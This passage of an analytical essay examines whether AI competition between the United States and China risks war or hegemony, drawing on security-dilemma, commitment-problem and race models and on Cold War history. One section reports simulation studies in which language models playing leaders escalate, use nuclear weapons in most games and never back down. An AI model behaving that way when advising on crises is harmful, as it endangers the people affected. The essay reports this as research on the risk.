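The political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposed models of arming in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the *spiral model*, both governments mainly want to be safe, but when one buys weapons as a precaution, the other takes this as proof of hostility and buys its own, which the first then sees as hostile too. Many historians see the years before 1914 this way. In the *deterrence model*, one government wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so a rival that fails to arm invites an attack. For example, Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and Germany invaded Poland a year later.

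The right policy in one model is disastrous in the other. If China's leaders mainly fear that the United States could disarm them, an American drive for dominance will make them more dangerous. If they mean to take Taiwan as soon as they can, American restraint may lead them to attack sooner. Both frightened and ambitious states build up their forces, so a government cannot tell from a build-up alone which kind it faces.

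Making a rival less secure may deter it from attacking, so it is not always a mistake. Paul Scharre discusses this point in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and says the problem is how the rival responds. The two sides may end up with the same military balance as before but less money, or with a worse kind of war. For example, Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered from it, and neither army gained much.

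Jervis later argued that the security dilemma is most severe when attackers have the advantage and when offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. It is unclear whether AI favours attackers, but it clearly meets the second condition. A model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in their own country's software can also find the same flaws in an enemy's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, call this a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could not separate military from civilian AI without seeing a state's military and economic secrets.

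A country's AI capability is also hard to measure. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. Photographs could not settle a similar argument about AI, because most of the progress is in data, private code and computing clusters. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, but not what it is doing with it. A government could also pretend to be ahead. The engineer Missy Cummings, in Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, suggests that a state could secretly have people do work that it attributes to an AI, and that its rivals might then spend heavily to match a capability the state doesn't have.

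### Whether military AI is an arms race

Scharre doubts that there is an AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two rivals of roughly equal strength increase their military spending unusually fast because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows by about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 per cent. By one estimate, the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget, which Scharre considered far too little to count as an arms race.

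Spending has grown since then. For 2026 the department asked for about $1.01 trillion, including $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The total was roughly 13 per cent more than the year before. China announced increases of about 7 per cent in its official defence budget in both 2025 and 2026. Only the American increase passes Wallace's test, although China's is faster than normal and its official budget leaves out some military spending. In January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion in 2027, an increase of almost half.

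Little of this money is for AI. The $13.4 billion is about 1.3 per cent of the American request, and most of the rest pays for people, ships, aircraft, missiles and maintenance. But AI spending has risen by about 18 per cent a year from $5 billion in 2020, which is the pace of an arms race. This growth rate is a rough estimate because the two figures cover different things.

Technology companies spend far more on AI than armed forces do. Scharre thought that counting this spending would weaken the case for calling the competition an *arms* race, since most of it does not go into weapons, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes a similar point about the leading companies. That argument was more convincing in 2021. The Department of War now wants the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release, so a data centre built to sell office software also adds to American military power. The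 two countries are in a security dilemma, but not yet in an AI arms race by Wallace's definition. A security dilemma can be dangerous at much lower levels of spending.

### What earlier arms races led to

In 1979, Wallace published the best-known test of whether arms races lead to war. He looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Twenty-three of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

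Other researchers soon found problems with this result. Wallace had divided each world war into many separate pairs of enemies, so two wars supplied most of his cases. When Paul Diehl counted the cases differently in 1983, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides became wars, and ten of the thirteen wars in his data had no such build-up before them. Later studies by Susan Sample, and by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, again found that arms races made war more likely. But Sample found the link was strong before 1945 and mostly disappeared afterwards, perhaps because of nuclear weapons.

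It is hard to tell whether arms races cause wars. Governments buy weapons when they expect a war, so a build-up may be a symptom of the danger rather than its cause. Studies that start from disputes also miss the arms races that prevented disputes. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race. Most become cautious, but 20 get into serious disputes, and 10 of those go to war. Another 100 pairs do not race, and 60 get into serious disputes, of which 12 end in war. A researcher who looked only at disputes would find that half led to war after a race and a fifth did without one, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

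Individual cases do not settle the question either. Britain had largely won its naval race with Germany by 1912, two years before they went to war over a crisis that began in the Balkans. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for decades without fighting each other directly. AI competition between the United States and China looks more like the cases after 1945, because both countries have nuclear weapons, but there are too few of those cases to be reassuring. It is more useful to ask how competition in AI could start a war.

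### Preventive war and the commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. One of his explanations for why states fight anyway is that a state that is getting stronger cannot credibly promise to keep the deal. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

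Suppose two states dispute a territory that is worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. Each values next year's benefit at nine-tenths of this year's, so holding the territory permanently is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A war would permanently settle who gets it, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The weaker state has an even chance of winning now, but its rival is growing, so the weaker state's chance will fall to one in ten next year.

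If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus 0.1 in war losses, or 4.9. If it waits, it can get at most the whole territory this year, which is worth 1. Next year a war would be worth only 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to it, so its rival has no reason to offer more than that. Discounted to today, that 0.9 is worth 0.81. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.81, less than the 4.9 expected from war, so the declining state attacks.

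Both sides would have done better to share the territory equally for ever, because each would get 5 instead of the 4.9 it expects from war. The rival might sincerely offer this, but a year later it would have a 90% chance of winning a war, and nothing would stop it from demanding nearly everything.

| Chance of winning next year | Cost of war to each side | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most | Result |
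|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 1.81 | War |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.96 | A deal is possible |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A deal is possible |

If the chance of winning falls only to 0.45, a war next year would still be worth 4.4, and peace can be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, slightly better than fighting. A slow decline can therefore be peaceful even if the total decline is large, because the rising state can keep compensating the declining state for each small step.

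The result also changes if war is very costly. If war costs more than 1, the declining state would rather give up the territory next year than fight with a one-in-ten chance, so it can count only on this year's 1. But war now is worth 5 minus its cost, so once the cost is above 4, peace is better even with the large shift. A nuclear war would cost both sides far more than most things they might fight over are worth, and this is the main reason to expect the United States and China not to fight a preventive war over AI. A government that believes its survival is at stake may still fight, because then the prize is enormous too.

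*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, assesses how likely such an attack is. According to the abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four factors that matter in their analysis: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The first three correspond closely to the numbers in the example.

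They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits the example too, since a state with a monopoly has a good chance of winning now and will lose it if the rival catches up. Some people called for such an attack while the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. In 1950 the US Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week. President Truman rejected the idea, although the Soviet Union had few bombs and could hardly reach American cities.

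Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is more worried. He points out that the nuclear rivals had years to develop hotlines and the idea of mutual deterrence, whereas AI could change the situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike, even with incomplete information. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also expect states to use force against a project that threatens them, and *The Manhattan Trap* bases its argument on the same fear.

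However, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A race might lead to war less directly. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war.

Burdette and Demelash are probably right about the next few years, when most leaders will doubt that AGI is close or that it would be decisive. But their estimate depends on those doubts, since they find an attack most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma, because telling leaders what AI might do could make them more willing to use force.

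### When both sides expect to win

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to hide what it knows or exaggerate its strength. Suppose both sides in the example above think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 7 − 0.1 = 6.9 from war and will not accept less in a deal. Together they want 13.8, but there is only 10 to share. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would settle for 4.9 and they could avoid war. Russia's government seems to have made this kind of mistake in February 2022, when it expected to take Kyiv within days.

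AI makes it harder for states to agree on their odds in a war, because its abilities are hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its networks were already compromised.

The attacker cannot easily correct this misunderstanding. If China had found a way to shut down American air defences, it could strengthen its position in a crisis by proving that it could do so. But the proof would show American engineers what to repair, and China would lose the advantage within days. It would have to keep quiet or make a claim that Washington might dismiss as a bluff. Missiles don't have this problem, because a government can parade them through the capital and still use them afterwards.

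Better AI might also reduce this danger by giving leaders more accurate forecasts. That would help most if both governments trusted the same forecast. If each relied on its own system, trained on its own secret data, they could disagree as much as before and be more certain that they were right. High costs of war also protect against this mistake. If each side expected war to cost 3, each would settle for 4 even if it still believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, so a deal would be possible.

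### Fear of a first strike

In a crisis, two states that both want peace may still fight because each fears that the other will attack first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

Suppose a leader rates the harm from being attacked first at 100. If the enemy could retaliate with almost everything it has, starting the war might bring harm of 95, so attacking would make sense only if the leader thought the chance of being attacked was above 95 per cent. But if the leader believed that an AI-guided strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons and reduce the harm to 30, attacking would make sense whenever that chance seemed to be above 30 per cent. The enemy can work this out too, which gives it more reason to attack first.

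In a crisis, a mistaken belief that AI could guide such a strike would be as dangerous as a real ability to do so. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Moscow feared an attack, but NATO had not intended to cause any alarm.

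States with secure nuclear forces can safely wait, and Horowitz argues that they are also less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A country that is sure it can retaliate doesn't need software that launches its missiles within seconds, but one that fears losing them on the ground might want it. This is still only a theory, but if it is right, an American attempt to make China's arsenal vulnerable could lead China to automate it, leaving the United States less safe than before.

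### Wars that move too fast for people

Machines could also start or widen a war that no government had chosen. An early example of the danger came in September 1983, when a much simpler Soviet computer system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to think, but he was able to doubt the system and correctly reported a malfunction.

Competition gives armed forces a reason to take away even those minutes. If one side's drones and missile defences react in a second, the other side cannot wait for an officer to approve each shot. Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed" and compares it with automated trading in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to each other helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent before they recovered most of the loss, all in little more than half an hour. Stock exchanges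 now halt trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody could impose such a halt on two armies.

Brundage calls the military equivalent a "flash war". For example, a patrol drone might treat another drone's sudden turn as an attack and fire, and the other side's systems would fire back at the ship that launched the patrol drone. By the time ministers heard about the first shot, dozens of sailors might be dead. Neither government would have wanted this, but both would be under pressure to respond.

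A border incident does not have to become a war. In 2019 India and Pakistan carried out air strikes against each other and Pakistan shot down an Indian jet, but both governments then de-escalated. A flash war becomes a catastrophe only if machines can keep escalating without permission or if leaders feel unable to stop. The United States, China, Britain and France have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments still allow states to automate conventional forces, and they do not prevent an officer from approving whatever the software recommends.

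Such deference may be worst soon after a new system arrives. Horowitz expects a period of hype when people overestimate the system and stop looking for errors. Later they may trust it too little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The batteries tracked and classified targets largely automatically, and their crews did not overrule them in the seconds available.

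### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models do when they play the leaders themselves. In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put eight copies of the same model in charge of eight imaginary countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

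All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even when the game began calmly. They often built up their forces in response to each other, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without additional training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so the results depended heavily on how developers had trained the model.

That experiment did not show whether people would have behaved better. In another study from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to language models that simulated such teams. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive.

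The models in these experiments are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They reasoned about commitment and misperception much as strategists do. But threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way, and the conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats believable. Even under acute pressure, no model conceded or withdrew. At most, they became less violent. *New Scientist* reported that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare.

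These tests measure how models play a game, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers may steer a story about a nuclear crisis toward a bad ending. It also has no family or city to lose. Even so, the results are a reason to test such models much more before letting them advise on threats. Defenders of superiority expect a strong, credible threat to make the other side back down, but the models in Payne's games did not back down. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

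### Whether it is safer to go faster

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection from Perry World House and RAND that if uncertainty about AI is dangerous, it might help to get through the uncertain period quickly. She thinks the greatest danger is an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She hopes that AGI, once it exists, will help leaders foresee how an opponent would react to a blockade or a sanction, so that fewer crises grow out of misunderstandings.

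Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments and companies could follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power and similar signs. The missile gap disappeared because satellites let the Americans count Soviet missiles, and it would have lasted longer if both countries had built their missiles faster and hidden them better. A race gives each side more reason to hide its work. Kreps accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret, and she proposes small, verifiable steps.

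Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes AI itself more dangerous because developers cut corners. By 2025 leading companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier some had held back finished models for many months. He admits that more practised testing explains part of the difference. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

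Armed forces also cut corners to meet deadlines. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the US military carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. A government inquiry blamed pressure to stay on schedule, as Scharre recounts.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short, and going faster would save little time and leave less for testing.

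In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled why competing teams might skimp on safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for all of them. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that all goes well and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster in which everyone loses everything.

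The result depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other, which is called enmity in the model. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. When there are two teams and each knows the other's skill, the leader can take precautions only up to its lead divided by the enmity. If it takes more, the other team will do better by dropping enough precautions to overtake it.

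| Leader's advantage in skill | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.25 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 per cent | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 0.3 | None | 40 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 0.5 | None | None | 50 per cent |

A close race between enemies is the most dangerous kind. Adding more teams usually makes it worse, because the leader is likely to have a smaller advantage. Information about skill can also make it worse. If two complete enemies know neither their own skill nor each other's, and any level of skill from 0 to 1 is equally likely, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. If they can see each other's skill, the average risk rises to about 67 per cent, because teams that know they are close take fewer precautions. This is a difficulty for Kreps, because openness about who is ahead may make a war through misjudgement less likely but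 an accident more likely, unless the teams can also see and agree on each other's precautions.

The deliberately simple model assumes that there is only one winner, that precautions always slow a team down and that the teams cannot make a deal. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that rivals could have a reason to cooperate when a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

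The table also supports part of the case for dominance, because a leader that is far enough ahead can be careful and still win. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model only the risk of accidents, and the losing team in their model never attacks. If the rival is a state, a lead big enough to make the leader careful might also make the rival choose to go to war now rather than wait until it is weaker.

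## What a state with overwhelming advantage would do

A state might gain an overwhelming lead in AI without causing an accident or a war. Other countries would then have to live with whatever it chose to do. No state has ever held such a position. The closest cases are the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs and the decades after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### The American nuclear monopoly

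The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, but for most of that time it gave the United States little usable military advantage. The country had nine warheads in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. Its bombers lacked fighter escorts and detailed information about targets, and American and Soviet conventional forces were about equally strong. President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the size of the stockpile in 1947, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) adds that the armed forces faced budget cuts after the war.

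Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union left Berlin and eastern Germany. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured striking at once. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post, quotes a line usually attributed to him: "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?"

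The post suggests that the United States held back because Americans would not have accepted killing millions of people except in self-defence. In a policy paper of April 1950, American officials wrote that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, but they also doubted that it would make the Soviet government surrender or stop its army from overrunning Europe. American restraint therefore came partly from weakness. A government whose AI could disable a rival's forces without killing many people would have neither of these reasons to hold back.

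The United States also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, on conditions. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven plans for international control of atomic energy from 1944 to 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the best known on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead". He adapted an earlier American report, which proposed that an international authority run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added swift penalties that no country could veto, and under his plan the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

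A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs first. Ten countries voted for Baruch's proposals that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it failed, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945. Truman had little room to offer more, because after news of Soviet atomic spying broke, he would have had to ask Americans to give up the weapon on Stalin's word, as the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* points out.

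The atomic monopoly gave the United States little control over events. When the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Stalin cut the road and rail links to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Transport planes kept the city supplied with food and coal for almost a year. The bomb did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade, though it may have discouraged him from shooting those planes down.

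American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. *The only completely safe course* (Fay, 2014) studies the period's intelligence estimates, which predicted the first Soviet bomb would come later than it did. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how such forecasts shaped policy. American aircraft detected the end of the monopoly by collecting radioactive dust from the Soviet test, though some senior officials still refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable evidence when someone first deploys superintelligence. A state leading in AI might therefore think it had a monopoly after losing it, or fear that it was about to lose one that was safe.

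Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the current American lead in AI with the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He finds American self-restraint in the late 1940s striking, but doubts that Xi Jinping would rely on it happening again. That doubt seems reasonable, because the United States had only a few dozen bombs and no sure way to deliver them. The fact that it did not try to rule the world then is weak evidence of what it would do with a weapon it could rely on.

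### American primacy after 1991

Dario Amodei, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, hopes that AI might bring an "eternal 1991" in which democracies stay permanently ahead. The years after 1991 are a better test of American behaviour than the atomic monopoly, because the United States could then win the wars it started. By 2003 it accounted for almost half of the world's military spending.

The United States did not use its overwhelming military strength after the Cold War to annex its neighbours, and in Bosnia in 1995 its air strikes helped end a war that European governments had failed to stop. But the political scientist Nuno Monteiro counted 13 years of war in the first 22 years after the Cold War, a much higher share than in earlier American history.

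In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. The invasion went ahead even though France, Germany and Russia opposed it, the UN Security Council did not authorise it, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops cross its territory. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed. Iraqis had no vote in the 2004 election, in which Americans re-elected President Bush.

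No two great powers fought each other in this period, as supporters of primacy point out, but they had not done so since the Korean War ended in 1953, so the peace was already 38 years old when American primacy began. Nuclear weapons may explain more of it than primacy does. At most, the record suggests that a dominant democracy can keep peace with other great powers while still going to war with weaker states.

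### Whether a hegemon keeps order

*Hegemonic stability theory* is the idea that the world works better when one state is strong enough to run it. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the 1930s slump became so deep because Britain could no longer keep markets open and lend to other countries during a panic, and the United States was unwilling to. Everyone benefits from safe seas and stable money, so each state would like others to pay for them. A hegemon gains so much from order that it may pay for it alone. It can also stop smaller rivals from arming against each other, because they know it would intervene.

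A hegemon's order may be well worth having for those it protects, but the hegemon decides whom to protect. Between 1808 and the 1860s, the Royal Navy freed about 150,000 Africans from slave ships, which no weaker navy could have done. Yet in 1839 the same navy went to war with China after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. China had to pay an indemnity, open its ports and give up Hong Kong. Chinese schoolchildren still learn that the war began a century of humiliation, which helps to explain why the word "hegemony" appears so often in Chinese statements.

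Critics of the theory doubt that order needs a hegemon. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions set up by a dominant power can keep working after it declines, because states still find them useful. A few large economies could also share the cost of keeping the seas safe.

States are also supposed to combine against anyone who becomes too strong, as most of Europe eventually did against Napoleon, but this check has failed before. By 221 BC, the Chinese state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals one after another, partly by bribing and dividing them. No grand alliance formed against the United States after 1991 either. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that it was too far ahead for others to catch, and that its distance from Europe and Asia made it less threatening. Coalitions work best against a state that is still rising. If an intelligence explosion took months,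 other governments might still be negotiating when it became too late to act.

### How AI could weaken the checks on a hegemon

Rulers have usually needed help from people who could refuse it. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for 11 years, but had to recall it in 1640 to pay for a war against the Scots. When Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

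AI could make both kinds of help unnecessary. A government that got most of its revenue from a few automated companies would not have to bargain with millions of taxpayers. Oil has had a similar effect in some countries. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that states dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, though later researchers have disputed whether oil was the cause. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so the effect is probably worst where institutions are already weak.

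*Liberty by Design* adds that institutions avoid some illegal acts because employees might refuse to carry them out or might tell the public. A fully automated ministry would have no such employees, though in theory its software could refuse instead. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a good soldier refuses an illegal command. But if the small group that gives the orders also writes those principles and decides when the system may be retrained, the safeguard depends on that group's consent.

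Other states have been the last check on a dominant state, since they could usually catch up. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on atomic weapons in four years. If automated research kept a leader permanently ahead, its rivals could not expect to catch up, and fear of later retaliation would no longer restrain the leader.

### Living at another state's mercy

The harms described so far come from what a hegemon does, but republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) holds that being at another's mercy is itself a wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a slave with a kind master who never interferes. The master could still interfere whenever he liked, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit calls this condition domination and has applied the idea to relations between states.

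The weaker side often changes its behaviour without being ordered to. In 1974, a Finnish publisher declined to print Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, about Soviet prison camps, for fear of offending Moscow. The Finnish translation was published in Sweden instead. A country that depended on a benign AI hegemon might teach its children a flattering version of history without being asked.

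Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, built a theory of security on this tradition in his book *Bounding Power*. According to Inoguchi's 2008 review, Deudney thinks people need protection from both anarchy, in which no authority restrains violence, and hierarchy, in which a ruler imposes order. His alternative is "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain each other. Geography or primitive weapons once provided some of this restraint. As technology removes those limits, people have to build institutions to replace them.

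In 2024, Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this approach to superintelligence in the essay *Bounding Power ~ ∞*. Katzke and Futerman cite it when they argue that republics have survived by keeping despotic power within bounds, and that superintelligence might be too powerful for any bounds to hold. The best possible result might then be "enlightened despotism", in which the owner of the superintelligence behaves well. That would be a failure by the standards of people who want a democracy to win, because they usually defend the American system for its checks and balances rather than for the kindness of its presidents.

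One reply is that weak states already live at the mercy of stronger neighbours. Paraguay could not stop Brazil from invading it, and Laos could not stop China. If this is a wrong, it has been common for centuries, and one distant hegemon might be better than several threatening neighbours.

This reply gives too little weight to what weak states gain from having more than one strong state to deal with. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt got the money from the Soviet Union. A country with only one possible patron has to accept that patron's terms. But rivalry between great powers has been disastrous for many weak countries, including Korea and Vietnam, so a small state might still prefer a hegemon, giving up bargaining power in return for peace.

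Inoguchi objects that Deudney does not make clear how the world would get to a system of mutual restraint without violence or a new hierarchy. The 13 American states made a similar transition in 1787, but they were small, shared a language and had just fought a war on the same side. Even so, their union broke down in 1861, and hundreds of thousands died before it was restored.

### Hegemony without conquest

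A dominant state could threaten other countries instead of invading them. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 attempts to coerce a country with threats between 1918 and 2001, and found that nuclear-armed states did no better than others. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states with larger arsenals than their opponents. It disputes four cases that supporters of superiority often cite, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and argues that weapons meant to prevent a catastrophe are poorly suited to winning concessions.

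AI might be more useful for coercion than nuclear weapons because it could do less damage. Nobody would believe a threat to destroy a city over a trade dispute, but a threat to cut the city's power for an hour, and then for a day, would be much easier to believe. The victim could repair its networks, but if the stronger state's AI always found another way in, each repair would only delay the next attack.

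A state that controls chips and models has similar power without attacking anyone. In March 2025, after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. It resumed sharing it when Ukraine agreed to support a 30-day ceasefire. A country whose hospitals, banks and air defences ran on American models would have even more to lose if the United States cut off access.

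Suppliers can also become targets. Ferguson suggests that China might respond to the American lead by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, which would give it a hold over the island that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China also has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need. As long as several countries control essential parts of the supply chain, none can dictate to all the others.

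The least aggressive route is to grow faster than everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Once AI and robots can do all the work, however, a larger economy might grow faster, because output can pay for more machines, which produce more output. In Forethought's equation, output after *t* years is *Y* / (1 − *kYt*), where *Y* is the starting output and *k* is a constant. The table applies this to two economies that start at 60 and 40 and initially grow by 6 and 4 per cent a year, which makes *k* 0.001.

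| Years from the start | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 per cent |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69 per cent |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86 per cent |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93 per cent |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 per cent |

Two months later the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so growth must leave this path at some point, but the gap could become enormous before it does. The smaller country would have lost almost all its economic weight relative to the larger one, even though its own output had nearly tripled.

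Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded freely with each other and had the same AI, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent if AI gave it the kind of boost that industrialisation gave Britain, and notes that the United States and its allies together are already above half. Cutting off trade with the rest would reduce their output, since no country makes everything it needs. But if output doubled every year, they would soon recover from even a threefold loss.

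Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. The leader has to invent each technology, but others can copy it by, for example, buying a robot and taking it apart. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn more by using their AI to run factories in a country like Germany than by keeping it at home, and the new machines would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to block copying. It thinks the most likely version is the United States and its allies extending today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

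A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects copying to become much harder. If AI systems did all the sensitive research, no human employee would know enough to leak it. But such secrecy would protect research better than it would protect products that a company sells abroad.

Members of such a bloc would also have to trust each other. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might prevent this. Smaller allies would still have reason to ask what would happen to them once the common rival no longer mattered.

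A state that outgrew the rest of the world economically would break no rule against invasion, and China's request about absolute *military* advantage does not cover economic growth. Growth alone would not give that state control over other countries, since even North Korea's nuclear weapons still deter invasion. To dictate to a nuclear power, it would first have to turn its wealth into weapons or use it as leverage. Its rivals might attack before then, a possibility that Forethought deliberately leaves aside.

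### When a small group captures the dominant state

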